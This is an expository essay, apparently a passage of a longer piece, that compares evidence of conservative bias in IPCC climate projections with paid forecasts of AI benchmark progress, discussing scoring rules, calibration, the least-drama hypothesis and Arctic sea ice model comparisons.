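# Conservative bias in climate assessments and in forecasts of AI benchmark progress

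## Projections, forecasts and how to tell whether they run low

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argued that climate scientists' assessments understate future climate change more often than they overstate it. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that in 2021 paid forecasters expected the best AI system to solve 12.7% of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by the middle of 2022, and that the best system solved 50.3%.

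Climate assessors and paid forecasters of AI benchmark progress have both made predictions that were too low, but they make different kinds of statements. A single miss, even a large one, is weak evidence of a consistent bias.

### What the IPCC produces

Most of the climate predictions in question come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set it up in 1988 to give governments regular assessments of climate science. According to the IPCC (2024), it has 195 member countries, hundreds of scientists volunteer to write its reports, and thousands of other experts review the drafts. Brysse and colleagues concentrate on Working Group I, which covers the physical science.

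The IPCC's authors assess published literature rather than doing new research, and they use a fixed vocabulary to state their confidence in each finding. At the start of each assessment, each working group sets cut-off dates for the studies its authors may use (IPCC, 2024), so a new report rests on evidence that is already somewhat old. If the thing under study is speeding up, that delay alone can make an assessment run low, even if its authors are not being cautious.

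The IPCC statements that readers usually take for predictions are mostly projections. In the glossary to its sixth assessment, the IPCC defines a climate projection as the simulated response of the climate to a scenario, which is an assumed path of greenhouse gas emissions or concentrations, aerosols and land use. A climate forecast, or prediction, starts from the actual state of the climate and estimates how it will evolve, usually with probabilities. For example, "If emissions follow this path, the world warms by two degrees" is a projection, while "The world will probably warm by two degrees" is a forecast, because it also depends on a prediction of emissions. According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely".

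When the climate changes more than a projection indicated, the models may have responded too weakly to greenhouse gases, or people may have emitted more than the scenario assumed. Only the first is a fault in the climate science. Brysse and colleagues do not always distinguish between the two. They count the fact that carbon dioxide emissions tracked the high end of the scenarios drawn up in 1999, with some hesitation, as fitting the pattern of underestimation. But a scenario is an assumption, not a forecast, so it is hard to see how it can be an underestimate unless somebody called it the likely path.

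Climate modellers usually run one model many times, or run many models, and average the results of this ensemble. Averaging removes most of the internal variability, the fluctuations that the climate produces without any outside push, and leaves an estimate of the response to greenhouse gases. The real climate is a single run that includes those fluctuations, so it can stay above or below the average for years even if the models are sound. A gap over a short period is therefore weak evidence that projections are too low or too high.

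### Benchmarks and paid forecasts

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test problems on which researchers score AI systems. The two most important here are MATH, which consists of math contest problems with free-form answers, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. Forecasters try to predict the state of the art, which is the best score any system has reached by a given date.

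Predictions of the top score on an AI benchmark are forecasts rather than projections, because the forecaster must also estimate inputs such as computing power and the number of people working on the problem. Looking back at how the MATH record rose to 69.6% by June 2023, Steinhardt noted that OpenAI had to release GPT-4 and someone had to train it further on mathematics. A climate projection would have included events of that sort in its scenario as assumptions.

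Forecasting contests reward accuracy using a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster maximises her expected reward by reporting what she believes. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a tempting rule that is not proper, which is to pay a meteorologist in proportion to the probability she gave to the actual outcome, rain or no rain. Under this rule she does best by announcing a 100% chance of rain whenever she thinks rain is more likely than not.

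The quadratic rule is proper. In the form in which *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) states it, the reward is 1 − (y − q)², where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Take a forecaster who privately believes there is a 70% chance that some AI system will pass a given score by June. Her expected reward depends on what she reports:

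| Reported probability | Bad rule (paid the probability given to the outcome) | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 70% (her belief) | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For the 70% row under the quadratic rule, the expected score is 0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.79. In general, a report that differs from the forecaster's belief by d lowers her expected score by d². A cautious report of 50% therefore lowers it by 0.04, the same as an overconfident report of 90%.

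Organisers of benchmark contests usually want forecasters to give a whole distribution over possible scores. The continuous ranked probability score applies the quadratic idea to this distribution at every threshold. It takes the forecaster's implied probability that the result will be below 10%, below 11% and so on, and penalises the squared error of each. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the score to work published in 1976 and confirms that it is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the distribution they believe.

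A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that this property is easily lost. Meteorologists often express a forecaster's score relative to that of a simple reference forecast, and the resulting "skill score" is generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

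A proper scoring rule gives a paid forecaster no financial reason to report less dramatic numbers than she believes. IPCC authors work under no such rule. Even a proper rule, though, may only weakly discourage small distortions. Under a quadratic rule, the expected penalty grows with the square of the distortion, so shading a probability by five percentage points adds only 0.0025, and a forecaster who worries about looking foolish might well accept that. Nor can any payment rule correct an honest mistake.

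### Signed error, bias and overconfidence

The simplest measure is the signed error, which is the change that occurred minus the change that was predicted. A positive value means the prediction was too low. For MATH in 2022, the signed error was 50.3 − 12.7, or 37.6 percentage points. Using the amount of change keeps the sign consistent for quantities that shrink. If modellers project that an ice cover will lose 1 million square kilometres and it loses 1.5 million, the signed error is +0.5 million, even though less ice remains than they projected.

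Signed error does not account for how uncertain the forecaster was. A ten-point miss is minor if the forecast range was 20% to 80%, but serious if it was 49% to 51%. The percentile of the outcome does account for uncertainty, because it measures the share of the forecaster's probability that lay below the actual result. In Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile and the MMLU result, 86.4%, at the 66th. His forecast was therefore slightly high for MATH and slightly low for MMLU, and neither result was a big surprise given his stated uncertainty.

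*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes the standard check, which looks at where outcomes fall within the predicted ranges over many forecasts. An ideal forecaster's outcomes spread evenly from the 0th to the 100th percentile, with about a tenth in each tenth of the range. If a forecaster tends to predict too low, outcomes crowd into the upper percentiles. An overconfident forecaster states ranges that are too narrow, so outcomes pile up at both ends. For example, if she gives 90% ranges for ten results, one should fall outside. If four do, two above and two below, she is overconfident but shows no sign of bias.

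A single outcome far out in the upper tail could mean that a forecast was too low overall or that its range was too narrow, so it helps to check the median as well. Steinhardt did this with AI experts who had forecast the 2024 MATH score in a tournament. Their median was 80%, close to his 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. A year later, forecasters on the site Metaculus collectively gave a 15% chance that the score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance that it would exceed his, compared with the 5% expected for a well-calibrated forecast. He concluded that the experts were probably overconfident in the tails, while the generalist forecasters in the same tournament had probably underpredicted progress systematically. This conclusion was provisional because he was judging one forecast by another before the result was known.

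Evenly spread percentiles don't guarantee good forecasts either. Gneiting and colleagues discuss a hypothetical forecaster who assigns each task at random to one of three students. One student always aims half a standard deviation too high, another aims half a standard deviation too low, and the third centres his forecasts correctly but makes them too wide. None of them issues a correct forecast, yet their pooled percentiles are almost perfectly even. Pooling all climate projections, or all AI benchmarks, carries the same risk. If scientists were regularly low on one quantity and high on another, the combined record could look unbiased.

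### How many misses make a bias

If a forecaster has no bias, each outcome is as likely to land above her median as below it. The chance that five independent outcomes all land above it is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, about 3%. That figure applies if someone named the direction beforehand. If a run on either side would have counted as evidence of bias, the chance doubles to 1 in 16, and the run must reach six to bring it back to 3%. A run with exceptions can also be unlikely. Nine or more outcomes out of ten land on a named side about 1% of the time, and eight or more do so 5.5% of the time.

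A record that is improbable under chance is better explained by bias only if bias makes it more probable, and by enough to outweigh the reader's initial doubt. Suppose eight outcomes in ten land above a biased forecaster's median. Each high outcome is then 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as probable under bias as under chance, and five independent high outcomes are together about 10.5 times as probable. A reader who initially gave bias one chance in ten, or odds of 9 to 1 against, would now think it slightly more likely than not, but four misses would not have been enough. About five or six independent misses on one side, with none on the other, is therefore a reasonable minimum.

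Several low predictions are stronger evidence of bias than one only if they are at least partly independent. If five quantities all depend on one factor, and scientists misjudged that factor, all five predictions will miss together. Even without bias, the chance that all five run low is then 1 in 2, the same as for a single coin toss. Brysse and colleagues give an example, though they do not present it as a problem. A review they cite found that the upper ocean had taken up 50% more heat between 1963 and 2003 than earlier calculations indicated, and that the sea had risen faster than projected. Water expands as it warms, so the first miss partly explains the second. Brysse and colleagues also treat this review as independent support for an earlier one, while noting that the two used much of the same data. A second team using the same tide gauges and satellites can catch an arithmetical mistake,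 but its result is not another independent test of whether projections run low.

Forecasts of AI benchmark progress also provide few independent tests of bias. GPT-4 set the June 2023 record on MMLU, and a further-trained version of it set the record on MATH, so the two results are not independent. Adding forecasters doesn't solve this, because a hundred forecasts of the same result still test against only one outcome, even if all of them miss.

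Errors in different forecasts usually overlap only in part. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, an average over n of them carries roughly as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent errors. With a correlation of one half, five errors are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of errors is equivalent to more than two.

Selecting which predictions to count can also make unbiased forecasts look too low. About ten of twenty unbiased predictions will run low, and someone who later collects the memorable ones can easily find five that did. Brysse and colleagues concede that the studies they reviewed cover only a small part of all climate projections, but add that the quantities involved are especially prominent in public debate.

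### What revisions give away

Many of these predictions are for 2050 or 2100, so nobody can score them yet, but their revisions can show bias before the outcome is known. A forecaster who already expects to raise her estimate next month has a reason to raise it today, so her current estimate should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. If she now says 40%, next month's news might move her to 60% or 20%, but if the two are equally likely, the average is still 40%. If she keeps revising in the same direction year after year, she is failing to learn from her own record.

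The test for bias is the average size of the revisions, and counting how many went up or down can mislead. Someone who gives a 10% chance of a major earthquake this year should lower it a little after every quiet month. Eleven small cuts in a row are no sign of bias, because one earthquake would have raised the figure to 100%. For projections, the test must also exclude revisions that came only from a change of scenario.

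AI forecasters have revised upwards. In the tournament just mentioned, the generalists' first forecasts for MATH in 2024 put the 95th percentile at 55%. They had not anticipated Minerva, a language model that raised the record from 7% to 50% in mid-2022, and their later forecasts were much higher. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) made predictions in mid-January about that year. By early March, its forecast for the length of software task that AI systems could complete half the time already looked clearly too conservative. Each of these is a single revision, so it counts as one toss, however large it is. The test becomes informative only when the same forecasters publish a series of forecasts.

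### Too low and reassuring

A sea level forecast that is too low is also too comforting, because more rise than predicted is worse news. But when the quantity is something people want more of, a forecast that is too low is too pessimistic.

Robustness is an image classifier's ability to give correct answers on pictures altered to fool it. If forecasters expect the best system to reach 70% on a robustness test and it reaches 65%, they have predicted too much progress. But their error is on the reassuring side, because the systems are easier to fool than they expected. The 2021 contest contained a mild case of this, in which progress on the robustness benchmark was somewhat slower than forecast, while progress on MATH and MMLU was much faster.

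Comparing forecasts of AI capabilities with forecasts of safety measures can separate two explanations that sea level projections cannot. Brysse and colleagues define caution as erring towards less alarming predictions. If AI forecasters shared that tendency, their forecasts would be too low on capabilities and too high on safety measures. If people simply find rapid change hard to imagine, their forecasts would be too low on both. The robustness result gives some support to the first explanation, but it comes from a single benchmark, and the explanation depends on a judgement about what counts as alarming. For example, a mathematician who wants a better assistant may not be worried by a MATH score of 50%.

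## The claim that climate scientists err on the side of least drama

Critics have accused climate scientists of alarmism for decades, often quoting the climate scientist Stephen Schneider's remark that researchers "have to offer up scary scenarios". Brysse and colleagues print the full passage, in which Schneider described a conflict between being effective and being honest, and said he hoped scientists could be both. They treat the accusation as testable, because scientists have made specific climate projections since the late 1980s, and by 2012 there were about two decades of outcomes to compare them with.

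Brysse and colleagues conclude that most of the projections were about right or too low, and they propose that a professional ideal of restraint helps explain the low ones. Three of the four researchers are historians or social scientists who study science, and the fourth, Michael Oppenheimer, is a geoscientist.

### The reviews behind the claim

Brysse and colleagues relied on reviews by others, mostly from 2007 to 2009, rather than scoring projections themselves. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues compared the projections in the IPCC's 2001 report with observations. They found that the world had warmed by 0.33°C in the 16 years since 1990, in the upper part of the projected range, and that the sea had risen more than 50% faster than projected. The US National Research Council judged in 2009 that IPCC projections "may have been too conservative" about emissions, surface temperature and sea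 level.

In the same year an international group of scientists issued *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, a survey of hundreds of papers published since the IPCC drafted its 2007 report. Temperature had risen about as fast as the models projected, by 0.19°C per decade over 25 years. Rainfall in already rainy regions, ice-sheet melting, Arctic sea ice loss and sea level had all changed faster than expected. A 2008 review by Roger Pielke Jr. fits the pattern less well, because he found that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, had projected too much warming and sea level rise.

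Some of the paper's other material does not compare projections with outcomes. Brysse and colleagues compared the IPCC's 2007 judgement on hurricanes with that of ten experts in 2010, and found the IPCC slightly more forceful about the most intense storms. The comparison rules out gross exaggeration by the IPCC only if the ten experts were right. The paper also points out that permafrost holds an estimated 1,672 gigatons of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere, and that no IPCC projection had yet included the carbon that thawing might release. The omission could well make projections too low, but it is not a measured error.

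They also cite a 2008 study by the climatologist James Risbey, who looked at how writers on climate change used words such as "catastrophic", "urgent" and "irreversible", and judged that the science supported those words. His finding is a good answer to the charge of alarmism, but it is slightly at odds with the least-drama hypothesis, since these writers evidently used dramatic words when they thought the facts called for them.

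Of the six remaining quantities, the projections got temperature about right and underestimated changes in the other five: sea level, ocean heat, ice sheets, sea ice and rainfall. Ocean heat and ice-sheet loss both contribute to sea level rise, so only roughly three of these misses are independent. Under the assumptions used earlier, a reader who started at odds of 9 to 1 against bias would still be at about 2 to 1 against.

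*Climate Scientists Erring on the Side of Least Drama* (dana1981, 2013), an approving summary of the paper on the website Skeptical Science, also limited the claim of conservatism to quantities other than temperature. It called the IPCC's temperature projections "exceptionally accurate".

### From low predictions to a norm of restraint

Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that several causes may contribute in any one case. For example, the climate may respond nonlinearly, so that predictions lag behind a system under continuous pressure. But they noticed that the errors were mostly in the same direction, and they looked for a cause in how scientists think they should behave.

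Scientists prize objectivity, dispassion and self-control. A prediction of very large sea level rise provokes emotion, which most scientists feel has no place in their work, so they ask for more evidence before accepting it than they would for a modest prediction. They also depend on their reputation among colleagues, and dramatic claims expose them to criticism. Brysse and colleagues suspect that such claims harm women's reputations more than men's, because other scientists may more readily dismiss women as emotional, but they leave that question to future research. In this account, scientists are trying to show good judgement and don't intend to understate anything, but their published estimates still come out low.

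Statistical convention adds to this tendency. Researchers commonly demand 95% or even 99% confidence before they claim to have found an effect. This keeps false alarms (Type 1 errors) rare, but it also means that researchers miss more real effects (Type 2 errors). However, the convention favours "no change" over change in either direction, so it would hold back a claim that hurricanes are weakening just as firmly as a claim that they are strengthening.

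Brysse and colleagues also mention anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one already has. Their example is climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. If early estimates put it at 3°C, scientists will tend to keep that number until they see strong evidence against it. In 2005 a large modelling experiment found a probability of nearly 5% that the true value exceeds 8°C, but the IPCC's 2007 report did little to explore what such a climate would be like.

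They acknowledge that attachment to an accepted figure should make scientists equally doubtful of results above and below it, so it can't explain errors that fall on one side. They answer that the reviews do show one-sided errors. The evidence that scientists dislike drama in particular, rather than novelty, therefore comes largely from the same short list of misses that this dislike is meant to explain. Independent evidence would have to come from cases in which the dislike itself is visible.

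### Hansen's reticence and Garnaut's mainstream

The NASA climate scientist James Hansen had already described such cases, most of them from his own career. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007), he recalls a court case between car manufacturers and California's air regulator. A lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He couldn't name one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern in conversations and emails with the relevant scientists.

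Hansen blamed incentives for scientists' reticence. In 1978 John Mercer had warned that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate, and Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative. He believed that scientists who preached caution also had more success getting research money. After he published a paper on the likely effects of fossil fuel use in 1981, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group. He conceded that this was subjective and that he could not prove reticence existed. According to BioEd Online, some colleagues were uncomfortable with what they saw as his impatience with the caution inherent in science.

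Brysse and colleagues object that Hansen describes scientists as wanting only to avoid being wrong, which does not explain the direction of their errors, since they can be just as wrong by predicting too little. They argue that scientists specifically fear predicting too much. They credit Hansen's 2009 book with moving towards this view, but his 2007 article already contains it. He writes there that concern about "crying wolf" is more immediate than concern about "fiddling while Rome burns".

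Hansen mostly describes scientists who hold alarming views and keep quiet. At a conference in the late 1980s, participants told a reporter that most of them would have agreed with Hansen in a secret ballot. If Brysse and colleagues are right, restraint also affects what scientists come to believe, and a secret ballot would not reveal that effect. Hansen thought reticence was "fine for the IPCC", whose authority depends on consensus, but he wanted a separate panel of leading scientists to report on sea level in plain language.

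Ross Garnaut, an economist who reviewed climate policy for the Australian government, raised a similar possibility in 2011, having noticed that new research either confirmed the established science or made it more worrying. Climate Code Red (2016), a campaign blog, quotes him as saying that predictions in many fields tend to stay "not too far away from the mainstream". Brysse and colleagues reply that a tendency to stay near the community's average would produce errors in both directions.

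That reply works only if the average is about right. If the evidence keeps moving in one direction and each researcher takes only a short step beyond the last accepted figure, every estimate will be too low, even if no one is averse to drama. This seems closer to what Garnaut meant. According to *Garnaut*, a Hot Topic blog post about his update, he wondered whether scientists were reluctant to get too far ahead of received wisdom in one stride.

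He gave an example from his own field. After China began its reforms in 1978, he described what they might mean for the Australian economy, and critics found his account implausible. It turned out to be an understatement, and he wondered whether repeated criticism of his optimism had held him back. He had understated good news, so an aversion to alarming conclusions cannot explain it.

### Attack from one side

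Freudenburg and Muselli (2010), in *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge*, attribute this conservative bias to causes outside science. They took the idea from Paul Hirt's history of logging on public land in the United States. Industry and the Forest Service supported research suggesting that high levels of logging were sustainable, and hired skilled experts to attack research suggesting otherwise. The accepted estimates of sustainable logging ended up more than twice as high as later work could justify. Hirt did not think the scientists were dishonest, only that they had examined the findings against heavy logging much harder than those in favor.

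Freudenburg and Muselli argue that industry and the think tanks it helps to fund attack findings that indicate serious climate change and publicise findings that indicate the opposite. In their account, mainstream scientists then add to the bias by trying to be fair. They take into account the less worrying findings, which have faced less criticism, and the consensus shifts towards them.

Freudenburg and Muselli reasoned that if the consensus understates climate change, new findings should usually turn out worse than it indicated. To test this, they collected 137 news articles about new research from the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*, covering the two hottest and two coldest months of 2008 and of each year from 1998 to 2002. Earlier research had found that these papers exaggerated scientific disagreement about warming, so Freudenburg and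 Muselli expected any slant to work against their hypothesis.

| New findings, compared with the consensus at the time | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 117 | 85.4% |
| About as expected | 15 | 10.9% |
| Less bad | 5 | 3.6% |

This resembles the revision test described earlier, and the ratio of 117 to 5 is lopsided. But the researchers counted articles without weighing how far each finding should move the consensus, and the articles are a poor sample of research. An editor who insists on quoting a sceptic in a political story may still prefer a study that found things worse than scientists had thought, because it makes better news. Freudenburg and Muselli acknowledge that journals also favour results that depart from earlier estimates, and they call their test an initial one. Even a perfect sample would not support their explanation over the others, because scientists who disliked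 drama would produce the same ratio.

Brysse and colleagues accept that political attacks contribute to scientists' low predictions, but they doubt that the attacks fully explain them. The attacks have been fiercest in the United States, while the IPCC draws its authors from around the world. The low predictions also began before some of the best-known attacks, such as the theft of climate researchers' emails in Britain. And scientists often resist outside pressure, sometimes by leaning the other way. They think the most important factor is that outside pressure and the profession's own values push in the same direction.

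### The Arctic ozone warning of 1992

Their main example of the two working together comes from ozone research. Between 2008 and 2011, Keynyn Brysse interviewed ozone scientists and assessment authors, while Jessica O'Reilly interviewed scientists who worked on the West Antarctic ice sheet. The interviews were open-ended, and the paper combines them with published research and press reports.

In January 1992 a NASA research campaign found greatly elevated levels of chlorine monoxide, a compound that helps destroy ozone, high above the Arctic. Sunlight would return in the spring and set off the destructive reactions. On 3 February NASA issued a press release warning that a major ozone hole, like the one over Antarctica, could open over the Arctic within months. The chemistry was sound, but some of the key reactions take place on cloud particles that form only in extreme cold. The late winter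 was warmer than expected, the particles did not form as they usually would, and no hole appeared.

The conservative press was scathing. A *Washington Times* editorial accused people at NASA of wanting to create a panic out of "ideological environmentalism", and the *Wall Street Journal* called the affair a blow to the agency's credibility. Melvyn Shapiro, a scientist at another federal agency, compared it to Chicken Little. A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". Severe losses did come later, in the winter of 2010 to 2011, when Arctic ozone fell to the lowest levels on record after an unusually long cold spell.

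The 1992 warning was an overprediction, so in a tally of errors it would count against the idea that scientists tend to underpredict. Brysse and colleagues instead use it to explain why scientists became cautious afterwards, and it explains the caution of NASA's press office fairly well. Brysse and colleagues say they know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for being too undramatic, although some scientists did criticize the IPCC's 2007 sea level range as too cautious.

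The evidence linking NASA's press releases to the IPCC's projections comes from the interviews. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse in 2009 that assessments follow a "crying wolf principle", and that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than the published ones. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, said each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He thought later authors had grown careful after seeing industry vilify Ben Santer, who led the 1995 report's chapter attributing warming to human activity.

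This is the most direct evidence in the paper, because both men describe a gap between what scientists thought and what they published. But the evidence is thin, because the paper gives no figures for the worse guesses, so nobody can compare them with the outcomes. It also fits Hansen's account of scientists holding back what they believe better than it fits an unconscious norm.

Brysse and colleagues trace geologists' preference for undramatic explanations to the nineteenth century and treat restraint as a core value of science generally. That restraint should also have lowered the projections in the IPCC's 1990 report, but Pielke found them too high for both temperature and sea level. Caution learned from the attacks of the 1990s would better explain the timing, although a single report is limited evidence.

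### Dinosaurs

Brysse and colleagues use the debate over the extinction of the dinosaurs to show that scientists can be restrained even without political pressure. In the 1980s and 1990s, geologists and palaeontologists argued over whether a giant meteorite had killed the dinosaurs more or less instantly. Many researchers resisted the idea, even though no industry had a stake in the answer. Anthony Hallam wrote in 1981 that it was "intuitively more satisfying" to look for causes among familiar phenomena. A year later, Dale Russell observed that his fellow palaeontologists tended to favour whichever hypothesis met a "principle of minimum astonishment". Stephen Jay Gould, who accepted the impact hypothesis early, complained that colleagues thought gradual change was part of the definition of science.

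The quotations do show scientists resisting a dramatic idea because it was dramatic. But geologists had their own reasons, since their discipline had established itself partly by rejecting floods and other catastrophes with religious associations. Brysse and colleagues concede that physicists and chemists do not share this history. The impact hypothesis also gave people in 1981 no cause for alarm. The geologists disliked sudden and unfamiliar change. Brysse and colleagues write of "surprising, dramatic, or alarming conclusions" as if these qualities went together, which they usually do in climate science but did not in this case.

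### Caution in groups

Brysse and colleagues suggest that the bias may be stronger in groups than in individuals. As evidence, they compare the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea level rise with estimates that individual scientists published soon afterwards. The IPCC projected tens of centimetres by 2100, leaving out future changes in ice sheet flow, while the individual estimates were as high as two metres. Other researchers had already observed that groups seeking consensus tend to drop extreme possibilities, and Brysse and colleagues add that the ones dropped are the more dramatic extremes.

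The individual estimates are hard to compare with the IPCC's because they came after its deadline and drew on newer research, although the IPCC's authors had seen some of that research in advance. Several of those authors told O'Reilly and others that they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had. To separate the effect of the group from the effect of the date, someone would have to ask each author for a private estimate before the meetings began and compare the average with what the group published.

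### Schmidt's objection

In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, a post on the blog RealClimate, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) rejected the hypothesis. He called the examples "weak tea" as evidence of an aversion to drama, and thought they showed a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. On this view, scientists leave out of their projections what they can describe but not calculate. He thought the failed ozone warning was a lesson in how to state the conditions on which a prediction depends.

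He also pointed out that plenty of scientists make dramatic predictions. In the 2010s Wadhams and Maslowski forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve. Keenlyside and colleagues announced imminent global cooling in 2008. Schmidt, who was among the critics of the sea ice forecasts, says they objected to the lack of physical reasoning and were not afraid of drama. Scientists also made a dramatic prediction of Arctic ozone loss in 2005, which he considers skilful.

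These cases show that some scientists speak out despite the norm, if there is one. Brysse and colleagues never claimed that it silenced everybody, and they expected its effect to be strongest in large assessments. A reader signing as "stefan" made a similar point under the post, writing that scientists like Wadhams were exceptions and that others suffer for speaking out. He added that people who have always lived in a stable world find it hard to believe in a very different one, and that drafting by consensus favours statements everyone can accept. Schmidt complained that the hypothesis is hard to debunk because reticent scientists won't admit to being reticent, but Shanklin and Harris had come close to saying that their colleagues were.

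His alternative still explains a good deal. Another commenter, Urs Neu, was sympathetic to the idea of a bias and observed that scientists tend to leave out whatever their models cannot simulate, such as ice-sheet instability. Carbon from thawing permafrost is another example. Leaving these out makes projections too low, but only because both processes happen to add to the change. The two explanations differ on processes that would reduce the change but that models cannot yet calculate. Scientists who simply prefer numbers would leave these out too, making their projections too high, whereas scientists who avoid drama would be inclined to include them.

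## Arctic sea ice: loss faster than the 2007 models showed

Brysse and colleagues list Arctic sea ice as one of five quantities that changed faster than projected. The low projections of ice loss came from computer models. Scientists did not set these numbers directly, so if caution lowered them, it was when scientists built the models or chose among them.

Arctic sea ice is frozen seawater. It grows through the winter, peaks around March and melts back to a low in September, so most comparisons use September. Researchers measure its extent by dividing the ocean into grid cells and adding up the area of every cell with at least 15% ice cover.

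### The comparison of 2007

*Arctic sea ice decline* (Stroeve, Holland and colleagues, 2007) compared the September sea ice record for 1953 to 2006 with the climate models that the IPCC used for its 2007 report. Satellites have measured the ice consistently since 1979. For earlier years, the researchers used a data set from Britain's Hadley Centre, which draws on early satellites and reports from aircraft and ships.

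"Arctic sea ice decline: Faster than forecast" (2007) examined 18 models and kept the 13 whose average September extent between 1953 and 1995 was within 20% of the observed average. Some centres had run their model more than once, so there were 29 runs to compare with observations. The table gives the percentage of September ice extent lost per decade.

| Period | Observed | Average of the models | Fastest single run |
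|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–2006 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 1979–2006 | 9.1 | 4.3 | 10.8 |
| 1995–2006 | 17.9 | 6.6 | 28.3 |

Over the full period the ice shrank about three times as fast as in the average model, and faster than in any run. In the satellite years, however, five runs, all from two models, had trends comparable to the observed one. March ice declines much more slowly, but the gap was similar from 1953 onwards, when it shrank by 1.8% per decade compared with 0.6% in the models. Stroeve and colleagues estimated that summer ice loss was about 30 years ahead of the models' average.

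The models were mostly reproducing the past, despite the paper's subtitle, *Faster than forecast*. Modellers based the twentieth-century greenhouse gas levels on observed records and used a scenario only for the last few years. Emissions higher than those in the scenario therefore explain very little of why the models underestimated the ice loss.

### How much of the loss greenhouse gases explain

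Stroeve and colleagues then estimated how much of the observed decline was due to greenhouse gases. They treated the average change across the models, which is the part the runs share, as the response to greenhouse gases.

"Arctic sea ice decline: Faster than forecast" estimates the share of the decline caused by greenhouse gases in two ways. The first divides the average modelled trend by the observed one, which for 1953 to 2006 gives 2.55 ÷ 7.77, or 33%. The second subtracts the models' average change since 1953 from the observed extent for each year, then measures the remaining trend. That trend was 62% as steep as the original, so this method attributes 38% of the decline to greenhouse gases. For 1979 to 2006, the two methods give 47% and 57%. Some of the models also included volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun, so these are strictly the shares for all outside influences together.

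The calculation assumes that the models' average response is correct, but the comparison casts doubt on that assumption. If real ice responds more strongly to greenhouse gases than the models' ice does, the true shares are higher. Stroeve and colleagues thought this quite possible.

If the assumption is correct, natural fluctuations would have to account for roughly two thirds of the decline since 1953. But when the researchers removed the shared trend from each run, no run had a remaining decline as large as the real Arctic's. So either the models responded too weakly to greenhouse gases, or they fluctuated too little on their own, or the Arctic went through something too rare to appear in 29 runs.

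If the real Arctic were one more run alongside the 29 simulated runs, it would have a 1 in 30 chance of showing the fastest decline. The runs came from only 13 models, so 1 in 14 may be a fairer figure. But the observed decline was much faster than the fastest run (7.8% against 5.4%), which makes luck less likely than either figure implies.

Chance can still strongly affect sea ice trends over shorter periods. CCSM3, a model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, produced declines of 2.7% to 10.8% per decade for 1979 to 2006 across runs that differed only in their starting conditions. The observed Arctic record is comparable to a single run, and nobody can repeat it to see how typical it was.

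There were signs that natural variability had added to the observed ice loss. Between 1989 and 1995 the Northern Annular Mode, a pattern of winds and air pressure around the Arctic, was in an unusually strong phase. The winds pushed much of the thickest ice into the Atlantic, and the thinner ice that remained melted more easily in later summers. To test how much the summers with the largest losses affected the trend, Stroeve and colleagues ended the record in 2001, before those summers. The observed trend fell only to 6.9% per decade, still far above the models' average of 2.2% and the fastest run's 4.3%.

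### Thick ice and warm water

In its announcement, *Models underestimate loss of Arctic sea ice*, the US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC), where Stroeve worked, suggested two physical reasons for the gap. Several models had ice that was too thick. Extent measures only area, so thick ice can lose a metre of thickness without reducing extent, while the same loss from thin ice may leave open water. The models may also have missed changes in winds and currents that carry heat to the Arctic.

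Either fault would weaken the ice-albedo feedback. Ice reflects most of the sunlight that reaches it, but open water absorbs it, so when a patch of ice melts, the exposed water warms and helps melt the ice around it. A model with thick ice exposes less water early in the summer, so the feedback starts later.

Stroeve and colleagues did not work out how much each fault contributed, but they noted that the two models closest to the satellite record represented sea ice in a relatively sophisticated way. Both included a range of ice thicknesses within each grid cell, which most models lacked.

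Some researchers went further and took the mismatch as evidence of a tipping point that climate models were too primitive to capture, according to a University of Reading blog post, *Arctic Sea ice decline and its impacts*. The post's author believed that a slow oscillation in the Atlantic had sped up the loss. The two explanations imply different futures for the ice, because an oscillation eventually reverses and would then stop speeding up the loss.

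### Record lows and forecasts of an ice-free summer

Stroeve's paper appeared in May 2007. Arctic sea ice shrank to a record low that September, and to a lower one in September 2012, which is still the smallest extent in the satellite record.

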